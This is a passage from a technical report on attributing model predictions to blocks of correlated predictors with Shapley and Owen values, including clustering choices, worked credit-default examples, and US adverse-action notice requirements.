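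One can choose a suitable cut by computing each hybrid's squared Mahalanobis distance, for which the outlier cutoff with five predictors is 12.8. Suppose all five predictors are standard normal with positive correlations. The explained case is 2 on A to D, the reference point is −1 on A to D, and E is 0 at both. The hybrids that swap whole pairs, such as (2, 2, −1, −1, 0), score between 9 and 10, while every hybrid that splits a pair scores above 34. A cut at 0.12 is therefore too low, since it separates C and D. A cut at 0.70 with complete linkage merges the pairs, which removes only acceptable hybrids and no longer distinguishes {A, B} from {C, D}. These results depend on the two points chosen. If they were far enough apart, the hybrids that swap whole pairs would also exceed the cutoff.

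Several rules choose the cut automatically. *Correlated variables in regression* (2012) stops before the largest jump in merge height. With average linkage, the largest jump in the example is from 0.15 to 0.575, so the rule gives three blocks. Because the rule compares successive merges, it always accepts the first one, and so groups some predictors even if none are related. *Handling highly correlated genes in prediction analysis of genomic studies* (2020) instead tries several thresholds and keeps the one whose groups predict best. This makes sense for building a model, but good prediction doesn't show that the hybrids of an existing model are plausible.

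Linkage deserves as much thought as the cut. Complete linkage guarantees that any two predictors in the same block are strongly related. SeqMaestro uses it to find near-duplicates, ensuring an absolute Spearman correlation of at least 0.8 within each cluster. Single linkage guarantees that no two predictors in different blocks are closer than the cut. This guarantee is more relevant to attribution, because hybrids combine values from different blocks, but the blocks can become large and include weakly related predictors.

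### Two datasets on loan default

Aas and colleagues explained a model of mortgage default trained on 12,696 customers. Its 28 predictors came from six daily series, including the balances on the checking, savings and credit card accounts and the number of transactions. For each series they calculated summaries such as the mean, maximum and standard deviation over the year. Most of the correlations were close to zero, but some groups of predictors were highly correlated with one another.

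They clustered the predictors using Kendall's τ and complete linkage, then cut the tree into twelve groups using a penalty that balances the spread within clusters against the number of clusters. One group contained the mean, maximum and standard deviation of the number of transactions, and another contained a single predictor. The penalty has a tuning parameter, which they set to 0.1 instead of the default of 1, so even this automatic cut involved a judgement. They recommend clustering once for the whole dataset. Separate blocks for each customer could fit better but would make explanations hard to compare.

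Aas and colleagues grouped correlated predictors mainly for presentation, because a list of the ten most important predictors can leave out a correlated set whose combined score is high enough to be included. They scored each group by adding up its members' Shapley values, which doesn't correct the values themselves. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk more than any other under their conditional estimate but lowered it the most under the version that assumes independence.

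Miroshnikov and colleagues used public data on credit card default, with 27,000 training rows. They removed sex, age and marital status, which left 20 predictors. Clustering these with MIC and cutting at 0.49 gave twelve blocks: one with all six monthly bill amounts, three with two monthly repayment statuses each, and eight single predictors. An analyst who grouped the predictors by meaning would probably have put all six repayment statuses in one block.

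Grouping the predictors into blocks changed the ranking. The customer's credit limit was more important than any single bill amount but less important than the six bill amounts as a block. Without grouping, the six columns, whose information overlaps, split the attribution and each ranked lower.

### Grouping by interactions in the model

*Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) groups predictors that interact in the model. Its example is f = x1 + 2·x2·x3, explained at (1, 1, 1) relative to a reference point of zeros. Ordinary Shapley values give each predictor 1. But starting from the reference point, changing only x2 or only x3 has no effect, while changing both adds 2. No split of this 2 between x2 and x3 describes the model well, so the method gives it to the block {x2, x3} and gives 1 to x1.

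The test for an interaction between two sets of predictors, S and T, is whether

| v(S and T together) − v(S) − v(T) | > ε

where v is now the change from the reference output and ε is a small tolerance. Testing every combination would take far too long, so the algorithm starts with one predictor and tests it against all the others at once. If there is an interaction, it halves the others and tests each half, and so on until it has found the individual predictors responsible. It adds these to the block and tests the larger block against the rest. When nothing more interacts, it starts a new block. The number of tests grows roughly in proportion to n log n for n predictors.

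The method found every block correctly on three invented functions of seven independent predictors. Sivill and Flach also report much smaller errors for it than for ordinary Shapley values, but they took the block's total as the true score of each member, so any method that divides the total among the members had to do worse.

Grouping predictors by interaction solves a different problem from grouping them by correlation. In the running example, the model x1 + x2 rises by 3 when either predictor changes from −1 to 2 and by 6 when both do. The test therefore finds no interaction and leaves x1 and x2 in separate blocks, and the calculation still uses the hybrids (2, −1) and (−1, 2). With a flexible model, the test also uses these hybrids and may detect an interaction that exists only outside the data.

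Sivill and Flach also offer a version with the conditional value function, which responds to dependence in the data as well. At the case (2, 2), knowing either predictor raises the expected output of x1 + x2 from 0 to 3.9, and knowing both raises it to 4. The two separate gains add up to 3.8 more than the joint gain, which puts the predictors in one block. This excess is 4ρ for a correlation of ρ, so a correlation of 0.1 still gives 0.4, and the blocks depend heavily on the tolerance. Sivill and Flach saw the blocks vary widely in this version. Another limitation is that the predictors in a model such as x1·x2·x3 all fall into a single block, which leaves nothing to compare.

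To keep inputs inside the data envelope, the analyst should group predictors by dependence and add any links she knows from subject knowledge. Two predictors that interact but are independent can stay in separate blocks, because every combination of their values is plausible.

### Faults in a partition

The most direct fault a grouping can have is that its blocks are still correlated with each other, and pairwise correlations can understate this. In the five-predictor example, no single predictor explains more than 9% of the variance of E (a correlation of 0.30), but A to D together explain about 18%. A better check is to predict each predictor from all the predictors in other blocks, using a flexible model if the relationships may be curved, and measure the share of variance explained on held-out rows. A and B explain 25% of the variance of C, so the three blocks are only roughly independent.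 Scoring the remaining hybrids, as above, shows whether this matters for a particular explanation.

Chaining is a typical problem with single linkage. Suppose a model uses twelve monthly balances, and the correlation is 0.8 between neighbouring months, 0.64 between months two apart, and so on. With a cut at 0.25, single linkage joins all twelve, although the first and last have a correlation of only 0.09. *TangledFeatures* (2025), a method for choosing among correlated distances in molecules, can form chains in the same way, because it links every pair above a correlation threshold and treats everything connected as one cluster. Average and complete linkage would instead divide the year into pairs of months, which puts the second and third months in different blocks despite their correlation of 0.8. The three pairs of repayment statuses in the credit card data may have arisen this way.

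A low minimum correlation within a block is a sign of chaining, and a high maximum correlation between two blocks is a sign of an artificial break. Neither linkage can resolve a true chain, because it has no natural place to cut.

A block can also hide a strong predictor that is only weakly correlated with the other members. Take the model 0.1·x1 + 0.1·x2 + 5·x3, where x1 and x2 rise from −1 to 2 and x3, which is independent of them, rises from 0 to 1. A block of all three gets a score of 5.6, of which x3 alone accounts for 5. Jullum and colleagues accept that grouping may disguise individual contributions of interest, but think it worth the risk when there are many predictors. In this example the risk is unnecessary, because moving x3 into its own block creates no implausible inputs. An analyst can look for such cases by checking whether any member is only weakly correlated with the rest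 of its block.

Opposite effects within a block cancel. In the running example, the model 3·x1 − 3·x2 gives 0 at both the explained case and the reference point, so the block {x1, x2} gets a score of 0, just as it would if the model ignored both predictors. Separate Baseline Shapley values would be 9 and −9, but computing them requires evaluating the model at the hybrids.

Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, studied this over whole datasets. They used models that add up a separate function of each predictor, and scored a block by the average absolute value of its members' combined contribution. In a simulation with a million rows, the outcome was 1 if x was larger than z and 0 otherwise. When x and z were independent, the block scored slightly more than either predictor alone but far less than their sum.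 When z was x plus noise, the block scored less than either one. They give age and medication as a realistic example, because older patients have a higher risk and take more of the medicine that lowers it. A low block score therefore describes the joint effect correctly, but it should come with a note on whether the model uses the block's members.

### Resampling and comparing cuts

Blocks also change with the sample. The standard error of a Pearson correlation ρ is roughly (1 − ρ²)/√n for normal data, which is 0.075 for a correlation of 0.5 and 100 rows. If the cut is at exactly 0.5, a new sample will put the pair on the other side of the cut about half the time. The analyst can measure this by drawing rows with replacement and clustering again, about 100 times, and recording how often each pair shares a block. In the five-predictor example, a cut at 0.30 would give the same pairs almost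 every time, even with 100 rows. A cut at 0.15 would separate C and D in about half the samples.

With many predictors and few rows, some correlations are high by chance. The real dataset in *Correlated variables in regression* has 1,000 predictors and 71 rows. Even if all the predictors were independent, one would expect the largest of the nearly 500,000 correlations to be about 0.5. Resampling the 71 rows doesn't fully expose these chance correlations, because they are present in every resample. Shuffling each column separately and then clustering shows how much block structure chance alone produces.

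The analyst can also compare explanations across several cuts of the tree. Jullum and colleagues write that there is no gold standard for grouping and that several groupings may be informative for the same prediction. If the same block ranks first whether the tree is cut into six blocks or twelve, that conclusion hardly depends on the cut. If a block drops in the ranking when it is split, the analyst should report both versions.

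Agreement between models is only a partial guide to choosing the cut. Miroshnikov and colleagues trained two types of boosted-tree model on the credit card data and compared their explanations at four cuts between 0.46 and 0.77. The two models' block scores differed less than their scores for individual predictors. At the highest cut, which left six blocks, the total difference between the block scores was about the same as the difference between the models' predictions. But part of this improvement is automatic. If all 20 predictors formed one block, its score would be the prediction minus the average prediction, so two models with similar predictions would always agree. Choosing the cut by agreement alone would therefore lead to larger blocks, and the analyst also has to consider how well the explanation still distinguishes between predictors.

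## Attributing one prediction to blocks

After choosing a partition, the analyst can compute Shapley values as before, but with whole blocks in place of single predictors. The value for each block is its joint block attribution. Alternatively, she can compute a Shapley value for each predictor and add up the values within each block to get a summed attribution. Both methods divide the same total among the blocks, but they can divide it differently.

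### Blocks as players

Let G be the number of blocks, T any set of blocks that leaves out block B, and t the number of blocks in T. The joint attribution of B is

φB = Σ over all T of [ t! (G − t − 1)! / G! ] × [ v(T with B added) − v(T) ]

This is the formula for single predictors with G in place of K, and v(T) is now the value when all members of the blocks in T are known. With a single reference point the analyst needs the model's output at 2^G inputs instead of 2^K, however large the blocks are. A model with 50 predictors in five blocks takes 32 runs, compared with about 10¹⁵ for separate attributions. The conditional version becomes cheaper too. With ten predictors in five blocks, the analyst has to estimate conditional distributions for 30 sets of known predictors instead of 1,022. (The "joint Shapley values" that Harris, Pymar and Rowat (2021), in *Joint Shapley Values*, propose are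 a different measure, which scores every set of predictors up to a chosen size, including sets that overlap.)

In the running example with three predictors, the explained case is (2, 2, 1), the reference point is (−1, −1, 0), and x1 and x2 form a block z. The formula becomes

φz = ½ [ f(2, 2, 0) − f(−1, −1, 0) ] + ½ [ f(2, 2, 1) − f(−1, −1, 1) ]

φ3 = ½ [ f(−1, −1, 1) − f(−1, −1, 0) ] + ½ [ f(2, 2, 1) − f(2, 2, 0) ]

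The block attribution uses only the four inputs that passed the plausibility check. The linear models x1 + x2, 2x1, 2x2 and 3x1 − x2 have separate attributions for x1 and x2 ranging from (9, −3) to (0, 6), but the block's score is 6 for all four models.

### Two declined applicants

Nair and colleagues apply this to their credit model, a monotone neural network with ten predictors. They took the distribution of each predictor from credit bureau data but simulated the correlations and the relationship between the predictors and default. Their f is the log odds of default, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability, and the lender declines anyone with p above 0.25. The reference point sets every predictor to its 75th percentile and has p = 0.016. The first applicant has p = 0.294 and the second p = 0.858. In log odds, the reference point is at −4.117 and the applicants are at −0.876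 and 1.797, so the differences to explain are 3.241 and 5.914.

The table shows each predictor's value and its separate Baseline Shapley attribution. Balances and credit age are in standardised units, the amount past due is on a log scale, and credit age has its sign flipped so that a higher value means a shorter history.

| Block | Predictor | Reference value | Applicant 1 value | Applicant 1 attribution | Applicant 2 value | Applicant 2 attribution |
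|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | Average card balance | −0.006 | 0.674 | 0.112 | 0.519 | 0.028 |
| Balance | Total debt | −0.001 | 0.562 | −0.008 | 1.968 | −0.201 |
| Credit age | Credit age (flipped) | −0.733 | 0.886 | 1.928 | 0.431 | 1.565 |
| Utilisation | Share of accounts over 50% used | 0.518 | 0.531 | 0.001 | 0.522 | −0.001 |
| Utilisation | Share of cards over 50% used | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.012 | 0.525 | −0.024 |
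| Delinquency | Accounts 30 days late, past 12 months | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.850 |
| Delinquency | Accounts 60 days late, past 6 months | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.984 |
| Delinquency | Amount past due | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.379 | 1.712 |
| Inquiries | Credit inquiries, past 12 months | 0 | 3 | 1.010 | 0 | 0 |
| Inquiries | Card inquiries, past 24 months | 0 | 4 | 0.186 | 0 | 0 |

For the second applicant, three of the four largest attributions go to measures of late payment. For the first, the 24-month count of card inquiries is further from the reference point than the 12-month count, but it gets less than a fifth of the credit. Nair and colleagues think this may be reasonable, since recent inquiries could matter more, but it may also be an artefact of the correlation between the two counts.

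Only 32 of the 1,024 corners behind these attributions keep every block whole, and some of the others describe applicants who could not exist. An account that was 60 days late in the past six months was also 30 days late in the past year, but a quarter of the second applicant's corners have two accounts at 60 days and none at 30 days. This applicant has the same inquiry counts as the reference point, so the corners give only 256 distinct inputs, 16 of which keep every block whole.

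Anyone reproducing the separate attributions should use the general Shapley weight given at the start of the report, because the formula that Nair and colleagues print for Baseline Shapley has (K − s)! where it should have (K − s − 1)!. With ten predictors, the printed weights would add up to 5.5 instead of 1. The published attributions add up to the right totals, so the error seems to be only in the printed formula.

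The next table compares the summed attributions, which follow from the table above, with the joint ones that Nair and colleagues report.

| Block | Applicant 1 summed | Applicant 1 joint | Applicant 2 summed | Applicant 2 joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 0.104 | 0.126 | −0.173 | −0.328 |
| Credit age | 1.928 | 1.925 | 1.565 | 1.785 |
| Utilisation | 0.013 | 0.018 | −0.025 | −0.018 |
| Delinquency | 0 | 0 | 4.546 | 4.476 |
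| Inquiries | 1.196 | 1.173 | 0 | 0 |

The two methods agree closely for the first applicant. For the second, credit age's score rises by 14%, although credit age is a block of its own and has not changed, and the balance block's negative score almost doubles. The two largest blocks are the same under both methods. Here, grouping the predictors matters more than which total the lender reports. Nair and colleagues simulated the defaults, so they could have compared both columns with attributions for the true function. They don't report that comparison, so we can't tell from this case which column is closer to the truth.

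A lender can use the same 32 runs to check whether a block was decisive. The cutoff of 0.25 corresponds to log odds of −1.10, so the first applicant missed it by only 0.22 and the second by 2.90. If the blocks' effects roughly added up, resetting either inquiries or credit age to the reference values would have been enough for the first applicant, while only resetting the delinquency block would have been enough for the second. The 32 runs already include resetting each block alone, so the lender can look up the answer without assuming that the effects add up.

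### Why the two totals differ

The change in output between the reference point and the explained case is the sum of the effects of single predictors and the interactions among them. The interaction of a set of predictors is the change in output when all of them switch from their reference values to the explained case's values, minus the single effects of those predictors and the interactions of every smaller set within it. The Shapley value gives each predictor its own effect and an equal share of every interaction it takes part in.

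Suppose that in the running example the model outputs 6 if x1 > 1, x2 > 1 and x3 > 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The output stays at 0 until all three predictors have switched, so the whole 6 is one three-way interaction. If the predictors are scored separately, each gets 2, so the attributions in the block {x1, x2} sum to 4, two thirds of the total. If x1 and x2 are scored jointly, the only players are the block and x3, and each gets 3, half of the total.

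We can judge which method is preferable by comparing the first model with one that outputs 6 if x1 > 1 and x3 > 0.5, without using x2. The two models disagree on only about 1% of cases because x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.95. In the second model, the separate attributions to x1, x2 and x3 are 3, 0 and 3, so the block of x1 and x2 gets 3 under both the summed and joint methods. The attribution to x3 stays at 3 in both models under the joint method, but under the summed method it drops to 2 in the first model merely because that model also uses x2, a near-duplicate of x1.

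This seems a better argument for joint attributions than the one Jullum and colleagues give, which is that sums of Shapley values are not generally proper Shapley values for the blocks. The sums come from Shapley values of a different game, and one could reasonably prefer that game if the members of a block measured distinct things. Summing is also more practical, because an analyst can regroup existing separate attributions as often as she likes, whereas joint attributions need a new calculation for each partition, as Miroshnikov and colleagues point out.

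With a fixed reference point, the two totals can differ only if some interaction involves three or more predictors. Both methods give a two-predictor interaction entirely to one block if both predictors are in that block, and otherwise split it equally between the two blocks.

Scoring the three delinquency measures jointly instead of separately raises credit age's share of an interaction most, from a quarter to a half, when the interaction involves credit age and all three measures. For the second applicant, credit age gains 0.220, so it must take part in higher-order interactions whose sizes add up to at least roughly 0.88 in log odds.

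Nair and colleagues looked for interactions between pairs of predictors and found noticeable ones only between the two balance measures and between the two utilisation measures. Each pair lies within a single block, so neither can explain the gap. Their checks covered pairs and averaged over the data, so they could easily miss a three-way interaction that appears only at certain corners. Such an interaction may be a real feature of the simulated customers or a product of how the network behaves at impossible inputs like those above.

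Models such as 2x1 and 2x2 give completely different predictions at the hybrids, yet their totals agree, so agreement between the totals is not evidence that the hybrids are harmless.

### groupShapley and its simulations

Jullum and colleagues' version, groupShapley, uses the conditional value function in the block formula. They prove that summed and joint attributions agree if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each block, and the blocks are independent. Each block's score is then its own function at the explained case minus that function's average. They add that real applications rarely meet these conditions, but that the two attributions may still agree.

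If all predictors are independent and interact only in pairs, a block's Shapley value equals the sum of its members' Shapley values, even when the pairs cross block boundaries. A term such as x1·x3 depends on only two predictors, so a block that contains x1 but not x3 affects it exactly as x1 alone would. The Shapley values of a sum of terms are the sums of the terms' Shapley values, so the equality holds for the whole model.

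The simulations of Jullum and colleagues mostly fit this. They used ten normal predictors with correlations between 0 and 0.9, in either three blocks of up to four predictors or five pairs. For 100 cases, they measured the average absolute gap between the sum of a block's individual scores and its joint score, after scaling each model's output to a standard deviation of 1. For linear models, the gap widened with correlation but not when products of predictors from different blocks were added. It was also larger with the larger blocks. When the correlation within blocks was fixed at 0.87, the gap stayed small as long as the correlation between blocks was small.

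One result conflicts with the identity. A model made of cosines plus terms of the form ab + ab² + a²b, with a and b in different blocks, showed a large gap even when all the predictors were independent. The exact gap is zero because every term involves at most two predictors.

Sampling error doesn't explain the difference between the two models. Jullum and colleagues estimated each conditional average from 1,000 random draws and give this as the reason that their gaps are never exactly zero. But for an output with standard deviation 1, the typical error of such an average is at most about 1/√1000, or 0.03. A gap between block scores combines several of these averages with small weights, so its error should be 0.01 or 0.02. The model with cosines alone had nearly the same sampling error without a comparably large gap. Something else in the computation probably went wrong, so the result should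 not count as evidence that pairwise interactions make the totals differ when predictors are independent.

Correlation does have an effect, however, as a simple example shows. Suppose the model is f = x3 and a block contains m identical copies of a predictor whose correlation with x3 is 0.6. All predictors are standard normal and equal 1 in the explained case. Knowing the block raises the expected output from 0 to 0.6, so its joint conditional attribution is 0.3, however many copies it contains. Its summed attribution is 0.6 × m/(m + 1), which is 0.3 for one copy, 0.4 for two and 0.54 for nine. Adding copies to the data therefore raises the block's summed attribution, even though the model uses none of them.

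### When the choice of value function stops mattering

Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that marginal and conditional joint attributions are equal if the blocks are independent. The calculation treats each block as either wholly known or wholly unknown, so when the blocks are independent, averaging over cases that match the known values gives the same result as averaging over all cases. For the model 2x1 at (2, 2), the two versions divide the output very differently between x1 and x2, but both attribute 4 to the block.

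Miroshnikov and colleagues show that joint marginal attributions are also stable when the blocks are independent, meaning that models with similar predictions on the data get similar joint attributions. This is not true of separate marginal values.

Summed attributions can differ between the marginal and conditional value functions even when the blocks are independent. Miroshnikov and colleagues give the example f = x2·x3, with blocks {x1, x2} and {x3}, where x3 is independent of the other two variables and all means are zero. At (2, 2, 1) the output is 2, and the average output is 0. The joint method gives each block 1 under both value functions, and so does the summed marginal method. The summed conditional method gives 0.68 to {x1, x2} and 1.32 to x3 because x1 predicts x2. Someone who knows only x1 and x3 would expect an output of 1.9, so the conditional value function contains a three-way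 interaction that the model does not.

Real blocks are at best nearly independent. Suppose two blocks contain one predictor each, the predictors have equal standardised values, and the model is linear and uses only one of them. The marginal version then gives the unused block no credit, while the conditional version gives it a share equal to half the correlation, which is 5% at a correlation of 0.1 and 15% at 0.3. A lender that wants the two versions to agree closely therefore needs quite low correlations between blocks.

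If the blocks remain correlated and the analyst knows which influences the other, she can use that knowledge to divide the attribution between them. van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, predict relapse-free survival for 845 patients with colorectal cancer and treat the gene data as one block. They assume that genes affect disease stage and not the reverse, so they average only over orders in which the genes come before the stage. In one of their small simulations, this restriction changed the gene variable from half as important as disease state to twice as important. The result depends on the assumed direction, which the data alone may not confirm.

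### Splitting a block's total among its members

An analyst may still want to know how much each member of a block contributed. Guillermo Owen, a game theorist, proposed the usual method in 1977. It averages a predictor's added contribution over only those orders in which the members of each block arrive one directly after another. Let m be the size of predictor i's block, U any set of its members that leaves out i, and u the number of predictors in U. With T and t as before, the Owen value of i is

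φi = Σ over all T and U of [ t! (G − t − 1)! / G! ] × [ u! (m − u − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(T and U with i added) − v(T and U) ]

The Owen values of a block's members always add up to the block's joint attribution. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas describe these values in *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley* as the result of applying the Shapley calculation again inside the block.

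In the three-way example, x1 and x2 each get 1.5 and x3 gets 3. For the near-identical model without x2, the values are 3, 0 and 3. The block's total is 3 for both models, but its division between x1 and x2 depends on which of the two equally good models the analyst has.

Owen values also need fewer hybrids than separate attributions. In the credit case they use 224 corners instead of 1,024, made up of the 32 whole-block corners and 192 that each split exactly one block. The improvement is smaller than it seems, because the corners that split a predictor's own block still carry as much weight as in separate attributions, which is half for each balance measure and two thirds for each delinquency measure. Dividing the 4.476 therefore still requires evaluating the combination of two accounts at 60 days with none at 30 days.

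Miroshnikov and colleagues also describe a rule that needs less computation, the two-step Shapley value. It scores a block's members while all the other blocks stay at the reference point, then divides the rest of the block's joint attribution equally among them. The credit case would need only 12 split corners. However, equal division can give credit to a predictor that the model does not use. For example, in the model without x2, x1 and x2 each get 1.5.

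Widely used software also computes Owen values. *ShapBPT* (2026), a paper on explaining image classifiers, credits the Partition Explainer in the SHAP library with first extending them from one level of blocks to a whole tree. The method repeatedly divides each block into smaller ones while keeping groups in other branches of the tree whole. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, warn that the method's effectiveness depends critically on how the analyst defines the groups. If the tree comes from clustering by correlation, the most similar predictors separate last. An analyst can then go down the tree until the next split would create hybrids that fail the plausibility check.

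In *Why Groups Matter*, Chen and colleagues explain a credit model's score for a borrower whose three past-due variables are 2, 2 and 5. Owen values give the past-due block much more weight than Baseline Shapley does, and they recommend Owen values whenever predictors form groups. For Nair and colleagues' second applicant, however, joint scoring slightly lowered the delinquency block's total. The direction of the difference depends on the sign of the higher-order interactions, so neither method consistently favours large blocks.

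### Blocks as reasons in a credit denial

A block's single score does not show which of its members was responsible. Jullum and colleagues explain a random forest that predicts car insurance claims from 23 predictors in three blocks. For a single mother of four, the block with the largest upward effect is "personal information", which has 13 members. They find this unsurprising because she drives 27 miles to work and has two children who drive, but the score could equally reflect her income, her job or her marital status. In the shorter paper, Jullum and colleagues suggest keeping any predictors of special interest separate and grouping the rest. This works if those predictors are not closely correlated with anything in the other blocks.

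In the United States, a lender has to put such a result into a letter. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the statement of reasons to be "specific" and to give the principal reasons for the decision. Writing that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) adds in its official interpretation that the reasons must relate to factors the system scored, and that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

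Under Appendix C of the regulation, a notice need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". But under the Federal Reserve's parallel appendix, a lender can't tick the closest reason on a sample form if that was not the factor it used.

Some blocks meet this standard easily. The sample form in Regulation B lists delinquent credit obligations and the number of recent inquiries as reasons, which are close to the names of two of Nair and colleagues' blocks. A label such as "personal information" would almost certainly be too vague. A useful test is whether the label would be a true and informative reason whichever member of the block drove the score. "Late payments" passes for all three delinquency measures. A label for a block that mixes debts with income would fail, because the applicant couldn't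 tell whether she owes too much or earns too little.

There is now less official guidance on this point. In a 2022 circular, the CFPB told lenders that using complex algorithms did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. A 2023 circular, which bears more directly on blocks, advised that if a lender cut a customer's credit because of her spending behaviour, a general reason such as "purchasing history" would usually not be enough. The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 circular in the same withdrawal. According to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the agency described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" but said that it would not rely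 on the documents in the meantime.

The regulation still requires specific reasons. The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on July 21, 2026, and amended other parts of the regulation. It covers disparate impact (neutral policies that affect some groups worse than others), discouragement of applicants, and special purpose credit programs, and its summary lists no change to denial notices. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued over the changes on October 29. Whatever the court decides on those three topics, a lender that reports block-level reasons will still have to judge how specific they must be.

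Starting January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and to give them a way to correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). Customers will then see the individual values even if the bank gives a block of predictors as the reason for the denial.

Lenders elsewhere could do the same without dividing any block's score. The second applicant's letter could give late payments as the main reason and length of credit history as the next. Under the first reason, it could list four accounts at least 30 days late in the past year, two at least 60 days late in the past six months, and the amount still overdue. She can check and dispute these facts from her file, and the lender can list them without running the model on any hybrids.

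## Using principal components instead of blocks

A joint block score combines the effect of the block's general level with the effect of gaps between its members. The second declined applicant in the credit case had far more total debt than the reference point but only a moderately higher card balance. A single balance score can't separate the effect of owing more from the effect of owing it somewhere other than on cards. Principal component analysis (PCA), which Nair and colleagues mention as an alternative, can separate them. It rewrites correlated predictors as uncorrelated weighted sums, called components, each of which can change on its own.

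### The sum and the difference

The first principal component is the weighted sum of the predictors that varies most across cases, among those whose squared weights sum to 1. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most under the same constraint while being uncorrelated with all the earlier ones, and there are as many components as predictors. The weights are called loadings, and the variances of the components are the eigenvalues of the predictors' covariance matrix.

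In the running example, x1 and x2 are standard normal with a correlation of 0.95, and the components are

u = (x1 + x2)/√2, with a variance of 1.95

w = (x1 − x2)/√2, with a variance of 0.05

The sum component u accounts for 97.5% of the total variance, and the difference component w for the remaining 2.5%. Any two standardised predictors with a positive correlation ρ have these components, with variances 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ. Without standardisation, the directions of the components depend on the units. If x1 were in cents and x2 in dollars, the leading component would be almost identical to x1.

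In terms of the components, the squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre is u²/1.95 + w²/0.05. A hybrid that mixes the components of two cases takes each term from one case or the other, so its squared distance cannot exceed the sum of theirs. Mixing two ordinary cases may give a somewhat unusual input, but its squared distance will be far below the 90 at (2, −1).

### Refitting, mapping back and summarising

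Analysts use components in three ways, and the resulting explanations don't describe the same thing.

One way to use principal components is to train a new model on them and explain that model. *Principal Components for Neural Network Initialization* (2025) describes this as common practice with neural networks. Standard software works without changes, but the explanation doesn't help an applicant whom the original model rejected, because it describes only the new model. The new model may also predict less well. Brenning (2021), in *Transforming Feature Space to Interpret Machine Learning Models*, compared random forests that detect rock glaciers (masses of creeping, ice-rich rubble) from terrain and satellite data. Accuracy was about 80% with the original predictors and 79% with the components.

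Brenning's own proposal is to keep the fitted model f and put a translation step in front of it:

g(u, w) = f( (u + w)/√2, (u − w)/√2 )

The analyst changes u or w, converts the result back to values of x1 and x2, and runs the original model on those. Any method that needs only a model's outputs can then treat the conversion and the original model together as a single model, g, whose predictors are u and w. The R package wiml wraps a fitted model in this way without retraining it.

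The last option is to describe each block by its leading component alone. This gives one number per block, as a joint block score does, but leaves out whatever the other components contribute.

### A worked case

The two predictors are equal at both the explained case used so far, (2, 2), and the reference point, (−1, −1). The difference component is therefore 0 at both points, so there is no attribution to divide between the components. The case (2, 1.5) is more informative because its predictors differ. Mapping the combinations of component values back to the original predictors gives four inputs.

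| Input | u | w | x1 | x2 | D² | Output of x1 + x2 | Output of 3x1 − x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained case | 2.47 | 0.35 | 2 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Reference point | −1.41 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1.0 | −2 | −2 |
| Hybrid: u from the case | 2.47 | 0 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Hybrid: w from the case | −1.41 | 0.35 | −0.75 | −1.25 | 3.5 | −2 | −1 |

Both hybrids have squared distances well below the outlier cutoff of 7.4. Changing x1 and x2 separately would have required running the model at (2, −1) and (−1, 1.5), where the squared distances are 90 and 63.

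The four-corner formula for two predictors applies to u and w unchanged. For the model 3x1 − x2 it gives

φu = ½ [ 3.5 − (−2) ] + ½ [ 4.5 − (−1) ] = 5.5

φw = ½ [ −1 − (−2) ] + ½ [ 4.5 − 3.5 ] = 1.0

The next table adds the other three models that predict almost equally well on real cases.

| Model | x1 and x2 scored separately | Sum component | Difference component | Joint block score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
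| x1 + x2 | 3 and 2.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| 2x1 | 6 and 0 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 2x2 | 0 and 5 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 5 |
| 3x1 − x2 | 9 and −2.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 6.5 |

The sum component scores 5.5 in every model, and the models differ only in the score of the difference component. The joint block score varies slightly between models because it includes both components.

The disagreement is also much smaller than before, because real cases differ so little in w. If an analyst fits a linear model to 1,000 rows with a noise variance of 4, the standard error of the attribution to x1 for this case is about 0.61, compared with about 0.18 for the sum component and 0.10 for the difference component.

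### Sharing the scores among the original predictors

Readers usually want scores for x1 and x2, and one natural way to convert the component scores back is to divide each in proportion to what each predictor contributed to the component's change. Between the reference point and the case, x1 rose by 3 and x2 by 2.5. For the model 3x1 − x2, the sum component's score of 5.5 splits into 3 for x1 and 2.5 for x2. In the difference component, the two contributions have opposite signs and nearly cancel, leaving a change of 0.5. That component's score is 1, so x1 gets 3/0.5 = 6 times the score and x2 gets −5 times. The totals are 3 + 6 = 9 for x1 and 2.5 − 5 = −2.5 for x2.

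These are exactly the separate attributions in the table. For a linear model, proportional sharing undoes the rotation and brings back the whole ambiguity.

Another rule splits each score by the squared loadings, which are ½ and ½ for both components. The two predictors, x1 and x2, then get equal shares under all four models, but only because the rule ignores the model.

Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, look for a principled middle way. They work with a predictor's importance over a whole population instead of for one case. They convert the predictors into independent hidden coordinates, score those, and pass the scores back according to how strongly each predictor responds to each coordinate. For linear models with normal predictors, this reproduces a formula that Genizi published in 1993. Let M be the symmetric matrix that gives the correlation matrix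 when multiplied by itself, and b the vector of coefficients. Hidden coordinate j scores the square of the j-th entry of Mb, and predictor l receives

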